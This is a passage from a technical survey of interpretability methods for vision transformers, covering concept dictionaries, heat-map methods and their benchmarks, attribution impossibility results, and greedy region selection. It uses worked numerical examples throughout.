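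The result of the shared-meaning test for filter 361 depends on whether "meaning" includes the visual pattern's role as well as its appearance. The pattern looks much the same everywhere, but its role is legitimate for pumas and reflects a fault in the training data for safes. A dataset explanation that named the filter "watermark" would therefore be wrong for pumas, and deleting the filter to remove the fault could make the model worse at recognizing them.

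Filters that respond to similar features can even contribute to a label with opposite signs. In a related network, four filters respond to buttons and keys. When the network classifies a remote control, the two filters for round buttons count in favour of the label, and one for keyboard layouts counts against it. For a laptop, the signs are nearly reversed. Merging the four filters into a single "button" concept would partly cancel out the positive and negative contributions, and the dataset average would make buttons look less important than they are.

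Some methods, such as CRAFT, learn a separate dictionary of concepts for each class, so there is no way to tell whether an albatross's "wing" is the same concept as a gull's. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses one dictionary for all classes. Its model classified a picture of basketball as volleyball, and the shared dictionary explains the error by showing that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores.

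FaCT is a model built to be interpretable, not a method for explaining an existing vision transformer. It places a sparse autoencoder inside the network and computes the class scores from the autoencoder's concepts. The surrounding layers, called B-cos layers, act as a matrix multiplication once the input is fixed. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of its concept contributions, and each concept's strength is exactly the sum of its pixel contributions. In the versions tested, which include a small vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos networks without concepts.

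Their measure of shared meaning, the C²-score, does carry over to post-hoc methods. It uses DINOv2 as an outside judge:

1. For each image I in which a concept is active, average DINOv2's features over the image, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. The result is a vector E(I).
2. Compare the vectors of every pair of images by cosine similarity, weighting each pair by the concept's strengths S in the two images, which are scaled to add up to 1 over all images:

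consistency = Σ over I ≠ J of S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)).

3. Average over all concepts and subtract the consistency of a "concept" with random maps.

The subtraction matters for class-by-class dictionaries because random maps had a consistency of 0.40 within a single class, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet. Images of the same class resemble each other even in randomly chosen regions. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, higher than single channels of a B-cos network (0.09) and the concepts of CRAFT and CRP. In a user study, the ranking of concepts correlated positively with the interpretability ratings of all 38 participants, and strongly (above 0.7) for 20 of them.

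The score has three limitations. Its formula leaves out pairs of an image with itself, so a perfectly consistent concept that is equally strong in ten images scores only 0.9. The evaluation used only the 5% of images that activated a concept most, so a concept could score well and still represent something else in images where it is weaker. The score also relies on DINOv2 to measure visual similarity. Whiskers and printed letters would probably have low similarity under DINOv2, which would give filter 361 a low score even though it detects white strokes in both.

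### Where a concept is active and what caused it

Because patches exchange information, the patch level can be misleading even when the levels agree. Suppose the sea patch in the toy albatross example has absorbed so much information from the wing patches that the dictionary assigns it to "wing". The concept map then shows three wing patches, and weighting the patches equally gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) for the image. Aggregation holds exactly, but the map labels a patch as wing where the photograph shows only water.

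Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, proposed a remedy called Causal Feature Explanation, which explains a concept's activation instead of the class score. It uses AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation designed for attention, to pass relevance from the position where the concept is active back through the autoencoder and the transformer to the input patches. The resulting map, called the activation's effective receptive field, shows which patches contributed to it.

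They tried this on sparse autoencoders for every layer of a large CLIP vision transformer. One concept, "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Its receptive field highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the concept appeared only when the pills occurred together with a frowning face. Another concept, "roaring face", required eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. In a poster on the same work, Han and colleagues add that the patches where this concept was active were unrelated to the mouth.

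The maps were checked with insertion tests, which add patches to a blank image and measure how quickly the concept's activation returns. Adding patches in order of their contribution restored the activation much better than adding them in order of the concept's own activation, at every layer compared. AttnLRP did best of the four methods for computing contributions. Ranking by contribution gave a modest gain even for concepts that are active on the same patches as their evidence.

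Deletion tests gave every method the same score, because removing the patch at the position under study immediately sets the activation there to zero. Insertion is therefore the only numerical evidence, and the usual doubts about masked images apply to it. A map with one score per patch also can't show that two things are needed together. For "despair", it can highlight both the pills and the face, but only removing each separately would show that neither is enough alone.

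For most concepts, the evidence lies in the patches where the concept is active. Han and colleagues inspected 100 concepts per layer by hand, and the share with evidence away from the active patches peaked at about 14%, in layer 22. Before layer 9, such concepts were scarce and were all active only at the class token. The class token has no position in the image, so a map of active patches can't show these concepts, but a receptive field can. These counts depend on the inspectors' judgement.

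*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a small share of concepts in DINO models, called "Elsewhere" concepts, that are among the three most important for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat. They are active on many patches outside the animal but vanish when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. The paper interprets them as "the object exists, but not in this patch". A reader who saw only the active patches would wrongly conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

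Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) extend the same group's earlier method in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They use an embedding paired with its receptive field as the unit at every level, and also measure how much a concept in one layer influences a concept in a later one. Two of their choices affect agreement between the levels. First, they learn the dictionary from one embedding per image, sampled with probability proportional to its contribution to the prediction. Their dataset-level concepts therefore describe the parts of images that influence the model, whereas uniform sampling would include much more sky and grass. Second, when they need one score per patch in a vision transformer, they take the length of the vector of contributions from all channels. Lengths are never negative, so contributions of 3 and −4 become 5 instead of −1, and the patch scores no longer add up to the activation.

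*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shifts the patch embeddings along a concept's direction and shows the effect by using a second network to turn the result back into a picture. It also traces which patch concepts support each concept at the class token. These supporting concepts can differ in where they are active and in how changing them alters the picture. Concepts active in the same places may encode different aspects of what is there, so correctly locating a concept isn't enough to determine what it means.

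### Background patches that store information about the whole image

The toy example gave the sea patch 60% of the attention, which is plausible in large vision transformers. Darcet and colleagues found that these models produce outlier embeddings in uniform background. The outliers show up as bright spots in attention maps, on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, as many patches of open sea do. In the 40-layer model they studied most closely, the outliers separated from the other embeddings around layer 15, and only after a third of the training.

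As with aircraft types, a linear classifier could identify most birds from a single outlier. It named the species correctly 84.9% of the time, close to the 91.3% for the class token. This changes how to read the weights (0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 0). If the sea patch is an outlier, the class token may have been retrieving information about the bird that the model had stored there. The weight of 0.6 would then correctly describe the route the information took, but the label "sea" would misidentify the evidence. Tracing the embedding back to its receptive field could show whether the information came from the sea or the bird.

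Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training models with registers, the extra blank tokens. On one dataset, a method that finds objects from patch embeddings then scored 55.4% instead of 35.3% with DINOv2, but 37.1% instead of 38.8% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Someone explaining a finished model can't retrain it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers to a trained model without changing its weights, which works about as well as training with them. The explanation then describes a modified model, as it does with the fine-tuned copies in deletion tests.

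Later papers differ on how general the problem is. Baxevanakis and colleagues looked for outliers in several kinds of model, defining them as the longest 2% of embeddings in each. This cut-off selects embeddings in any model, so the evidence has to come from how they differ from the rest. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, describe a broader problem they call lazy aggregation, in which the model uses irrelevant background patches as shortcuts to represent the whole image. They attribute it to attention that spans the whole image and to training labels that describe only the image as a whole. Their remedy, which selectively integrates patch features into the class token, improved results on 12 benchmarks.

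Registers can also break the link between patch and image explanations. Lappe and Giese point out that, with registers, the class token's output is no longer a weighted average of patch information alone. If half of its attention goes to registers, the weights on the four toy patches add up to 0.5, and rescaling them to 1 would produce a concept vector that looks complete but accounts for only half of the attention. An aggregation rule for such a model needs a separate entry for the registers, and the information in that entry has no location in the image unless one traces it back to its source patches.

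## Where heat maps fall short on vision transformers

Researchers designed many heat map methods for convolutional networks, in which each cell of the last feature grid still mainly describes its own area of the image. A vision transformer mixes information across patches from the first layer and predicts the class from a separate token, so these methods can fail on it.

The broadest comparison is the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight models: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the plain vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs that restrict, replace or supplement ordinary attention. One of their localisation tests, the Pointing Game, checks whether a map's brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. A random pixel passes about 61% of the time, because the objects are large. They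 measure stability with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the image is altered slightly, so lower values are better.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F(x) be the class score for image x. The simplest heat map, called a saliency map, gives pixel i the score |∂F/∂xᵢ|, and Input×Gradient gives it xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Both depend only on how F behaves very close to x, so they can miss a strong influence. Suppose the albatross score equals the wing's contrast until the contrast reaches 1, and then stays at 1. In a photograph with a contrast of 2, the slope is zero, so both methods give the wing's pixels a score of zero even though the albatross score depends entirely on the wing's contrast.

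Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often a black one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a baseline contrast of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the wing gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. In general, the pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Gradient methods work best when the gradient changes smoothly between similar images, but in deep networks it can change sharply. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) observed pronounced noise from this in vision transformers but none in language models. In the benchmark, saliency maps were also much less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with a Max-Sensitivity of 2.69 compared with 0.77. Integrated gradients became only slightly less stable (0.89 to 1.11), but its Pointing Game score fell from 0.92 to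 0.64, barely above that of a random pixel. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did better on both measures on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.70 and a Pointing Game score of 0.85.

### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM works on a grid of internal activations instead of pixels. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of channel k at grid position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. The method gives each channel one weight, its average gradient, and adds up the weighted channels:

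αᵏ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  map = ReLU(Σₖ αᵏ Aᵏ).

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, which is exact if the network averages each channel over the grid and computes the class score from those averages. ViT-B/16's class score doesn't depend on the final patch embeddings at all, so their gradients are zero and the map would be blank. The usual remedy is to use the patch vectors that enter the last block. These can affect the score only through the class token's attention, and a channel's effect differs between patches. If the gradient for the "wing" channel is 0.6 at one of four patches and 0 at the other three, Grad-CAM applies a weight of 0.15 to all four.

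Despite this mismatch, Grad-CAM had the best Pointing Game score on ViT-B/16, at 0.93. A stricter test measures how much of a map's total attribution lies inside the object's outline. Grad-CAM placed 56% there, compared with 18% for a uniform map.

Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight, which Nishankar and colleagues write as

αᵏᵢⱼ = D₂ / (2D₂ + S · D₃).

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ, and S is the sum of channel k over all positions. The two terms in the denominator, 2D₂ and S · D₃, can cancel, which makes the weight unstable. If D₂ is 0.1 and S · D₃ is −0.19, the weight is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If S · D₃ is −0.201 instead, the weight is 0.1 / (−0.001) = −100. An invisible change in the image can therefore reverse a weight's sign and make its magnitude ten times larger.

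On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a mean Max-Sensitivity of 17.18, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A rerun on 100 images showed that a few extreme cases dominate the mean. The median was 2.03, while the worst image reached 523. Even the median was about eight times Grad-CAM's (0.24). Twelve images produced no usable map.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that cancellation is likely when every patch affects the class score through one shared softmax. The results across models fit this argument. On Swin-B, which computes attention only within small windows, the two methods were almost equally stable (0.206 and 0.204), but on MaxViT-S, which also attends across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ was six times less stable. Nishankar and colleagues add that local attention leaves fewer terms in the denominator's sum, but the formula doesn't support this, because S covers every position whatever kind of attention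 the model uses. A small denominator explains how the weights can become very large, but not fully why this happens only in some transformers.

### Attention rollout

Rollout needs no gradients. It treats attention as a flow of information and multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1},  R₀ = I.

A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that skips the attention step. The class token's row of the last R gives the heat map.

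Repeatedly multiplying attention matrices can make two patches' shares nearly equal even when no single layer mixes the patches strongly. Suppose each patch gives 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to the other in every layer. After adding the identity and halving, each patch keeps 0.85 of its own content per layer. The difference between the two patches' shares is multiplied by 0.7 in each layer, so after twelve layers it is 0.7¹² ≈ 0.014, and the shares are 0.507 and 0.493.

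Rollout's scores on ViT-B/16 show the same flattening. It was by far the most stable method, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.090, but its Pointing Game score was 0.64 and its sparseness only 0.13. Like the constant explainer, it is stable largely because an almost uniform map has little room to change. Its formula does not include the class score, so it produces the same map for "albatross" as for any other class. It also leaves out the value vectors that attention multiplies.

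### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the basis of concept relevance propagation, passes the class score backwards. It divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total should stay the same in every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that an activation function that works on one number at a time passes its relevance on unchanged.

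Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the weights and the values. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) showed that sending relevance through both factors of such a product does not preserve the total, and corrected for this by rescaling the two parts. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance equally between the factors. It then has to pass the weights' half through the softmax. If xᵢ is a match score before the softmax, sᵢ the weight after it and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the match score receives

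xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Match scores of 1.10 and 0 give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If all the relevance, 1, is on the first weight, the first match score receives 1.10 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.73 goes to a constant term that belongs to no patch. Achtibat and colleagues count this part as preserved because, they argue, a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output is constant. They also found that earlier rules that forced the total to stay on the inputs could become numerically unstable. But anyone who reads the heat map as a division of the class score among patches will find part of the score missing.

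AttnLRP had a Pointing Game score of 0.83 and a Max-Sensitivity of 0.93 on ViT-B/16, a better combination than any plain gradient method achieved. But it needs a rule for every operation in the network, and the published software has no rules for the attention in the six newer transformers, so the benchmark has no AttnLRP results for them.

### LIME, SHAP and RISE

These methods hide parts of the image and record how the class score responds. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model

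F ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. The coefficients wᵢ are the heat map.

SHAP approximates Shapley values from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added to those already visible, taken over all possible orders of adding regions. Each wing therefore gets credit even when either one alone is enough for the full score, a case that removing one region at a time misses. If the full score is 2, each wing adds 2 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other and 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 1. Exact values for 196 patches would require about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so practical versions use only a sample of them. The benchmark uses GradientSHAP, which estimates the values from gradients.

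RISE covers the image with N random masks Mₘ and gives pixel p the average class score over the images in which it was visible:

RISE(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₘ F(x ⊙ Mₘ) · Mₘ(p).

E[M] is the average share of visible pixels, and ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel. Even an irrelevant pixel is often visible together with the bird, so all pixels share a large common score and the useful differences between them are small.

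These methods do not require a particular architecture, but they rely on the model's responses to partly hidden images, so the doubts about masking in deletion tests also apply to them. A vision transformer also often keeps its prediction when large areas are missing, which leaves little change to measure. LIME in its usual form cannot use the cleanest option, leaving out whole patch vectors, because its superpixels follow colour boundaries and cut across the patch grid.

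### The benchmark as a whole

The table compares the two reference models, with sparseness for ViT-B/16 only. Rollout and AttnLRP require attention, so they have no values for ResNet-50.

| Method | Pointing Game, ResNet-50 | Pointing Game, ViT-B/16 | Max-Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Max-Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Sparseness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.64 |
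| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 3.29 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| VarGrad (variance of noisy gradients) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 16.41 | 0.78 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.59 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | 0.09 | 0.13 |
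| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion (sliding grey square) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.31 | 1.68 | 0.87 |

A method's rank on one model only weakly predicts its rank on another. Across pairs of models, the correlation between Pointing Game rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the average for shuffled ones. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less compute. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, worse than choosing a pixel at random.

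Some of the scores are high largely because the test is lenient. Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 on three models, but on these it placed only 51 to 60% of its total attribution inside the object's outline. By that stricter measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

Faithfulness correlation, which could not separate the methods (p = 0.57), hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the model's output with the sum of the hidden pixels' heat map scores. Average values ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. The settings may partly explain this, since each test changed only 224 of 50,176 pixels (0.4%), which may hardly affect a robust model's output. A second measure, which removes pixels cumulatively, came closer to separating the methods, but its p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.055 after correction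 for the number of tests.

Faithfulness measures can also disagree. Wu and colleagues ranked individual images by their own coefficient, SaCo, and the ranking correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those from four existing measures. The four existing measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to include the measure used.

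LIME had the highest sparseness on seven of the eight models. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this partly to its coarse regions and advise against treating sparseness as a measure of quality. But coarseness can't be the only cause. Rollout, which gives one score per patch, and RISE, which also starts from coarse masks, had the lowest sparseness on ViT-B/16.

The benchmark has several limitations that its authors acknowledge:

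- All results come from one random seed. Faithfulness correlation used the software's default number of pixels but 20 runs per image instead of the usual 100, and Max-Sensitivity used only three altered copies.
- With eight models, the statistical tests can detect only large differences between methods.
- The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so a difference between two of them may come from size instead of architecture.
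- Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one software library and 0.27 with another implementation.

How the maps are processed also matters. Before scoring, the benchmark replaced every value with its absolute value, so a patch that counted strongly against "albatross" looked the same as one that counted strongly for it.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the published tables. In the Pointing Game columns for three of the newer models, all 33 scores end in an even digit, such as 0.62 and 0.88. Runs on 50 images would produce this pattern, but with 1,000 images about half of the rounded scores should end in an odd digit. The table of running times lists SmoothGrad at 20.9 milliseconds and a saliency map at 31.9, although SmoothGrad requires many gradients and a saliency map only one. The large failures are probably real despite these problems, but small differences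 deserve little weight.

### Maps that find the object but don't add up

A heat map can pass a localisation test even when its scores are no longer connected to the prediction. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) showed this by extending AttnLRP to five newer transformers without deriving rules for their special operations. Where a rule was missing, the software used ordinary gradients instead.

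The failure comes from normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its overall size no longer matters. If multiplying all inputs by the same number leaves the output g unchanged, calculus gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ = 0.

For inputs of 3 and 1, the function g = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) outputs 0.75, but Input×Gradient gives the inputs scores of 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to zero. The first input still has the highest score, so a test that checks only which input scores highest would pass this map. Treating the denominator as a constant fixes the problem by giving the inputs scores of 0.75 and 0, which add up to the output.

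HiLRP (hierarchical relevance propagation) applies this repair throughout the network. It sorts the network's operations into four types (linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisations and rearrangements) and has one rule for each. Each rule preserves the total relevance, so any sequence of rules does too. In the table, a relevance sum of 1 means the pixel scores add up to the class score.

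| Model | Naive extension: Pointing Game | Naive extension: relevance sum | HiLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: relevance sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The naive maps on EfficientViT-B2 locate the object in 93% of cases but do not show how the class score is divided across the image. HiLRP's relevance sums are also far from 1, because its guarantee covers only the patch vectors and the rules for the first convolutions lose relevance on the way to the pixels. On EfficientViT-B1, its pixel map accounts for only 13% of the class score, so calling the map a decomposition of the prediction overstates what it shows.

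Unlike AttnLRP, HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the values. In an ablation, this kept 82% of the total relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule. The trade-off is worse localisation on ViT-B, where HiLRP scored 0.70 in the Pointing Game and AttnLRP 0.78. The map also leaves out any effect a patch has by changing the attention weights. For example, if a wing patch makes the class token attend to the bill, the map attributes that effect to the bill.

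The study also compared the heat maps with sampled Shapley values, as a check independent of localisation. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin and PVT-v2, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

*HiLRP* and the August benchmark share a lead author and most of their Pointing Game scores, but *HiLRP* gives the sample size for these scores as 100 images instead of 1,000. *HiLRP* attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the lack of a final spatial grid. The benchmark team instead attributes it to features that vary unusually little between positions, and their explanation has better evidence because they checked directly and found a 7 by 7 grid.

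### Signed scores and a steadier gradient

Two other methods from 2026 try to repair heat maps on ordinary vision transformers. BiCAM, from *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keeps negative scores, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. For each head h in a layer, it gives patch j

αₕⱼ · (vₕⱼ · wₕ),

where αₕⱼ is the class token's attention to the patch, vₕⱼ the patch's value vector and wₕ the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output. The scores are sums over the heads and the last eight of the twelve layers. A patch with high attention but a value vector near zero now gets almost no credit, and one whose values push the score down gets a negative one. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, a query for "tusker" marks the elephant as support and the zebra as evidence against. A negative score refers to the effect of a tiny change, so it doesn't prove that removing the zebra would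 raise the score.

The patch-removal tests in which BiCAM led on ImageNet also covered two other datasets (higher is better):

| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

VOC and COCO are collections of photographs that often show several objects. BiCAM leads on all three datasets, though only narrowly on ImageNet. Other settings were more faithful on VOC, where using all twelve layers gave 0.475 and smoothing the attention weights more strongly gave 0.490. Both made localisation much worse, and BiCAM uses the settings that best matched the objects. Fitting the map to what people see in the image made it somewhat less faithful here.

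*DAVE* addresses the noise in the gradient. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. With a single number, F(x) = a(x) · x, and the derivative has two parts:

F′(x) = a(x) + a′(x) · x.

The first part is the weight the model applied, and the second reflects how that weight would change. Suppose a(x) oscillates between 0.49 and 0.51, with a slope that reaches 10 in either direction. At x = 1, the derivative then swings between about −9.5 and 10.5, although the applied weight barely changes. DAVE discards the second part in every layer. It repeats this for 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, realigns the resulting maps and averages them, which suppresses patterns tied to the patch grid. It then multiplies this average by the image to produce the heat map.

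DAVE scored highest on one localisation measure on all four standard models, with 60.2% against 58.4% for AttnLRP on ViT-B and 65.8% against 53.8% on the newer DeiT-III. On a second measure it was slightly behind the best method on ViT-B. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the class probability fell more slowly with DAVE than with any competing map. This checks whether low-ranked pixels are unimportant, but a full removal test would also check whether high-ranked ones matter. DAVE drops the second part of the derivative, so like HiLRP it loses information about how a patch influenced the attention weights.

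### What scores that add up leave undetermined

Better engineering may reduce noise, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on an entire class of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). People often use a feature's score in a heat map to infer how the model would respond if that feature changed. The theorem concerns this use and has four premises.

1. The method is complete: its scores add up to F(x) minus the average output on a baseline, such as a black image.
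2. The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes that one wants to know about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

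Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two. Now consider any test that uses only the feature's score to decide between two behaviours, for example whether the class score rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity and specificity be the test's success rates on the two kinds of model, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

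The proof constructs two models for which a feature has the same heat map score, but which respond in opposite ways when the feature changes. In an example with one feature, the contrast of the wing, the baseline is 0 and the photograph's value is 0.8. In model A, the albatross score climbs steadily from 0 to 0.5 at a contrast of 0.8. In model B, it climbs from 0 to 0.7 at a contrast of 0.6, then falls to 0.5 at 0.8. Completeness requires a heat map score of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both models, but more contrast would raise the albatross score in model A and lower it in model B. Conversely, changing a model only at the baseline changes its heat map but not its behaviour near the photograph.

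The result is a worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients gives misleading scores for a particular trained transformer. The fourth premise also fits ReLU networks exactly, but a standard vision transformer uses smoother functions and can only approximate the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with random a and a suitable baseline, the score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

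They also trained small convolutional networks on three image datasets and tested whether heat maps could predict the effect of changing single pixels. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. A single pixel has little effect on most predictions, so these results are weaker evidence about whole patches.

Several kinds of question remain answerable:

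- For a sufficiently small change, the gradient reliably indicates whether the model responds. It is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.
- If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- For larger changes, one can alter the feature and run the model again.

The last option comes with its own guarantee. Suppose the question is whether the output moves by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

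1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels in one example. Darkening the wing and running the model once is therefore a better way to learn whether the label would change than inferring it from the heat map.

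### What an exact heat map would still leave out

Suppose two models both compute the albatross score as 4 · wing + 2 · feather, but one recognises a wing by its shape and the other by its colour. In the toy photograph, the true contributions of the patches are 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for both models. A heat map with these values adds up to the score of 2.5 and ranks the patches correctly in any removal test. The map is the same for both models, although painting the wings white would change the answer of only one. A more faithful or stable heat map of the photograph would still not distinguish them, because it shows only where the evidence is, and the models differ in how they recognise a wing.

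Collecting more heat maps does not explain how a model behaves across a dataset either. The wing may fall on patch 57 in one photograph and on patch 120 in the next, so averaging the maps position by position shows mainly where photographers tend to place birds. That regularity is strong enough to distort evaluations. In the tests for *HiLRP*, a bright spot fixed at the centre of every image had a higher average precision than any real heat map method. To find out whether a model relies on wings across a thousand albatross photographs, someone has to work out what the bright patches have in common from one photograph to the next, but a heat map contains only their positions and scores.

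## Explaining a prediction by selecting image regions

A heat map ranks patches but doesn't show how many of them the model needs. Region selection looks for a small part of the image that is enough for the prediction, and it checks each candidate by running the model on it. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding the highest-scoring set of at most k regions. Even an image with 25 regions has 53,130 possible sets of five, so the method builds a single set one region at a time.

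### Scoring a set of regions

1. Cut the image into a grid of patches (10 by 10 for photographs of birds) and rank the patches with an existing heat map method.
2. Group patches of similar rank into regions. With four patches each, this gives 25 regions, whose patches need not touch.
3. Start with an empty set. Compute the score F that would result from adding each remaining region, and add the region with the largest gain.
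4. Repeat until the set has k regions.

F adds up four parts with equal weight. Let S be the set and x_S the image with everything outside S blacked out.

- Consistency is the similarity between the model's features for x_S and the target class.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the rest of the image, so it is high when little evidence remains outside S.
- Confidence is the certainty about x_S of a second network, which is trained to report its own uncertainty.
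- Effectiveness adds up each region's distance to the most similar other region in S, which favours variety.

The tests used only convolutional networks. For a ResNet-101 on 600 bird photographs, the heat map method HSIC, which measures how strongly the output depends on random masks, had an insertion score of 0.684 and a deletion score of 0.065. Adding region selection raised the insertion score to 0.726 and lowered the deletion score to 0.061. Ranking all 25 regions takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 evaluations of F. Each evaluation runs the network at least twice, once on the selected part and once on the rest, so each image needs at least 650 runs.

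The method depends heavily on the initial heat map. When Chen and colleagues left it out and searched over the 100 plain patches, the insertion score was 0.616, lower than for HSIC alone.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Adding the best region each time works well if a region's gain shrinks as the set grows. Formally, F is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every region α outside T,

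F(S ∪ {α}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {α}) − F(T).

Suppose we can select from three regions of the albatross photograph (wing A, wing B and a feather), and that the model needs to see only one wing. Selecting either wing or both gives a score of 2.0, and adding the feather always raises the score by 0.5.

| Region | Gain at the start | Gain after wing A |
|---|---|---|
| Wing A | 2.0 | – |
| Wing B | 2.0 | 0 |
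| Feather | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The greedy search picks a wing and then the feather, for a total of 2.5, the highest of any pair. A method that ranked the regions by their individual scores would pick both wings, for a total of only 2.0.

If F also never decreases when a region joins the set, and is zero for the empty set, a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that

F(greedy set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(best set) ≈ 0.63 · F(best set).

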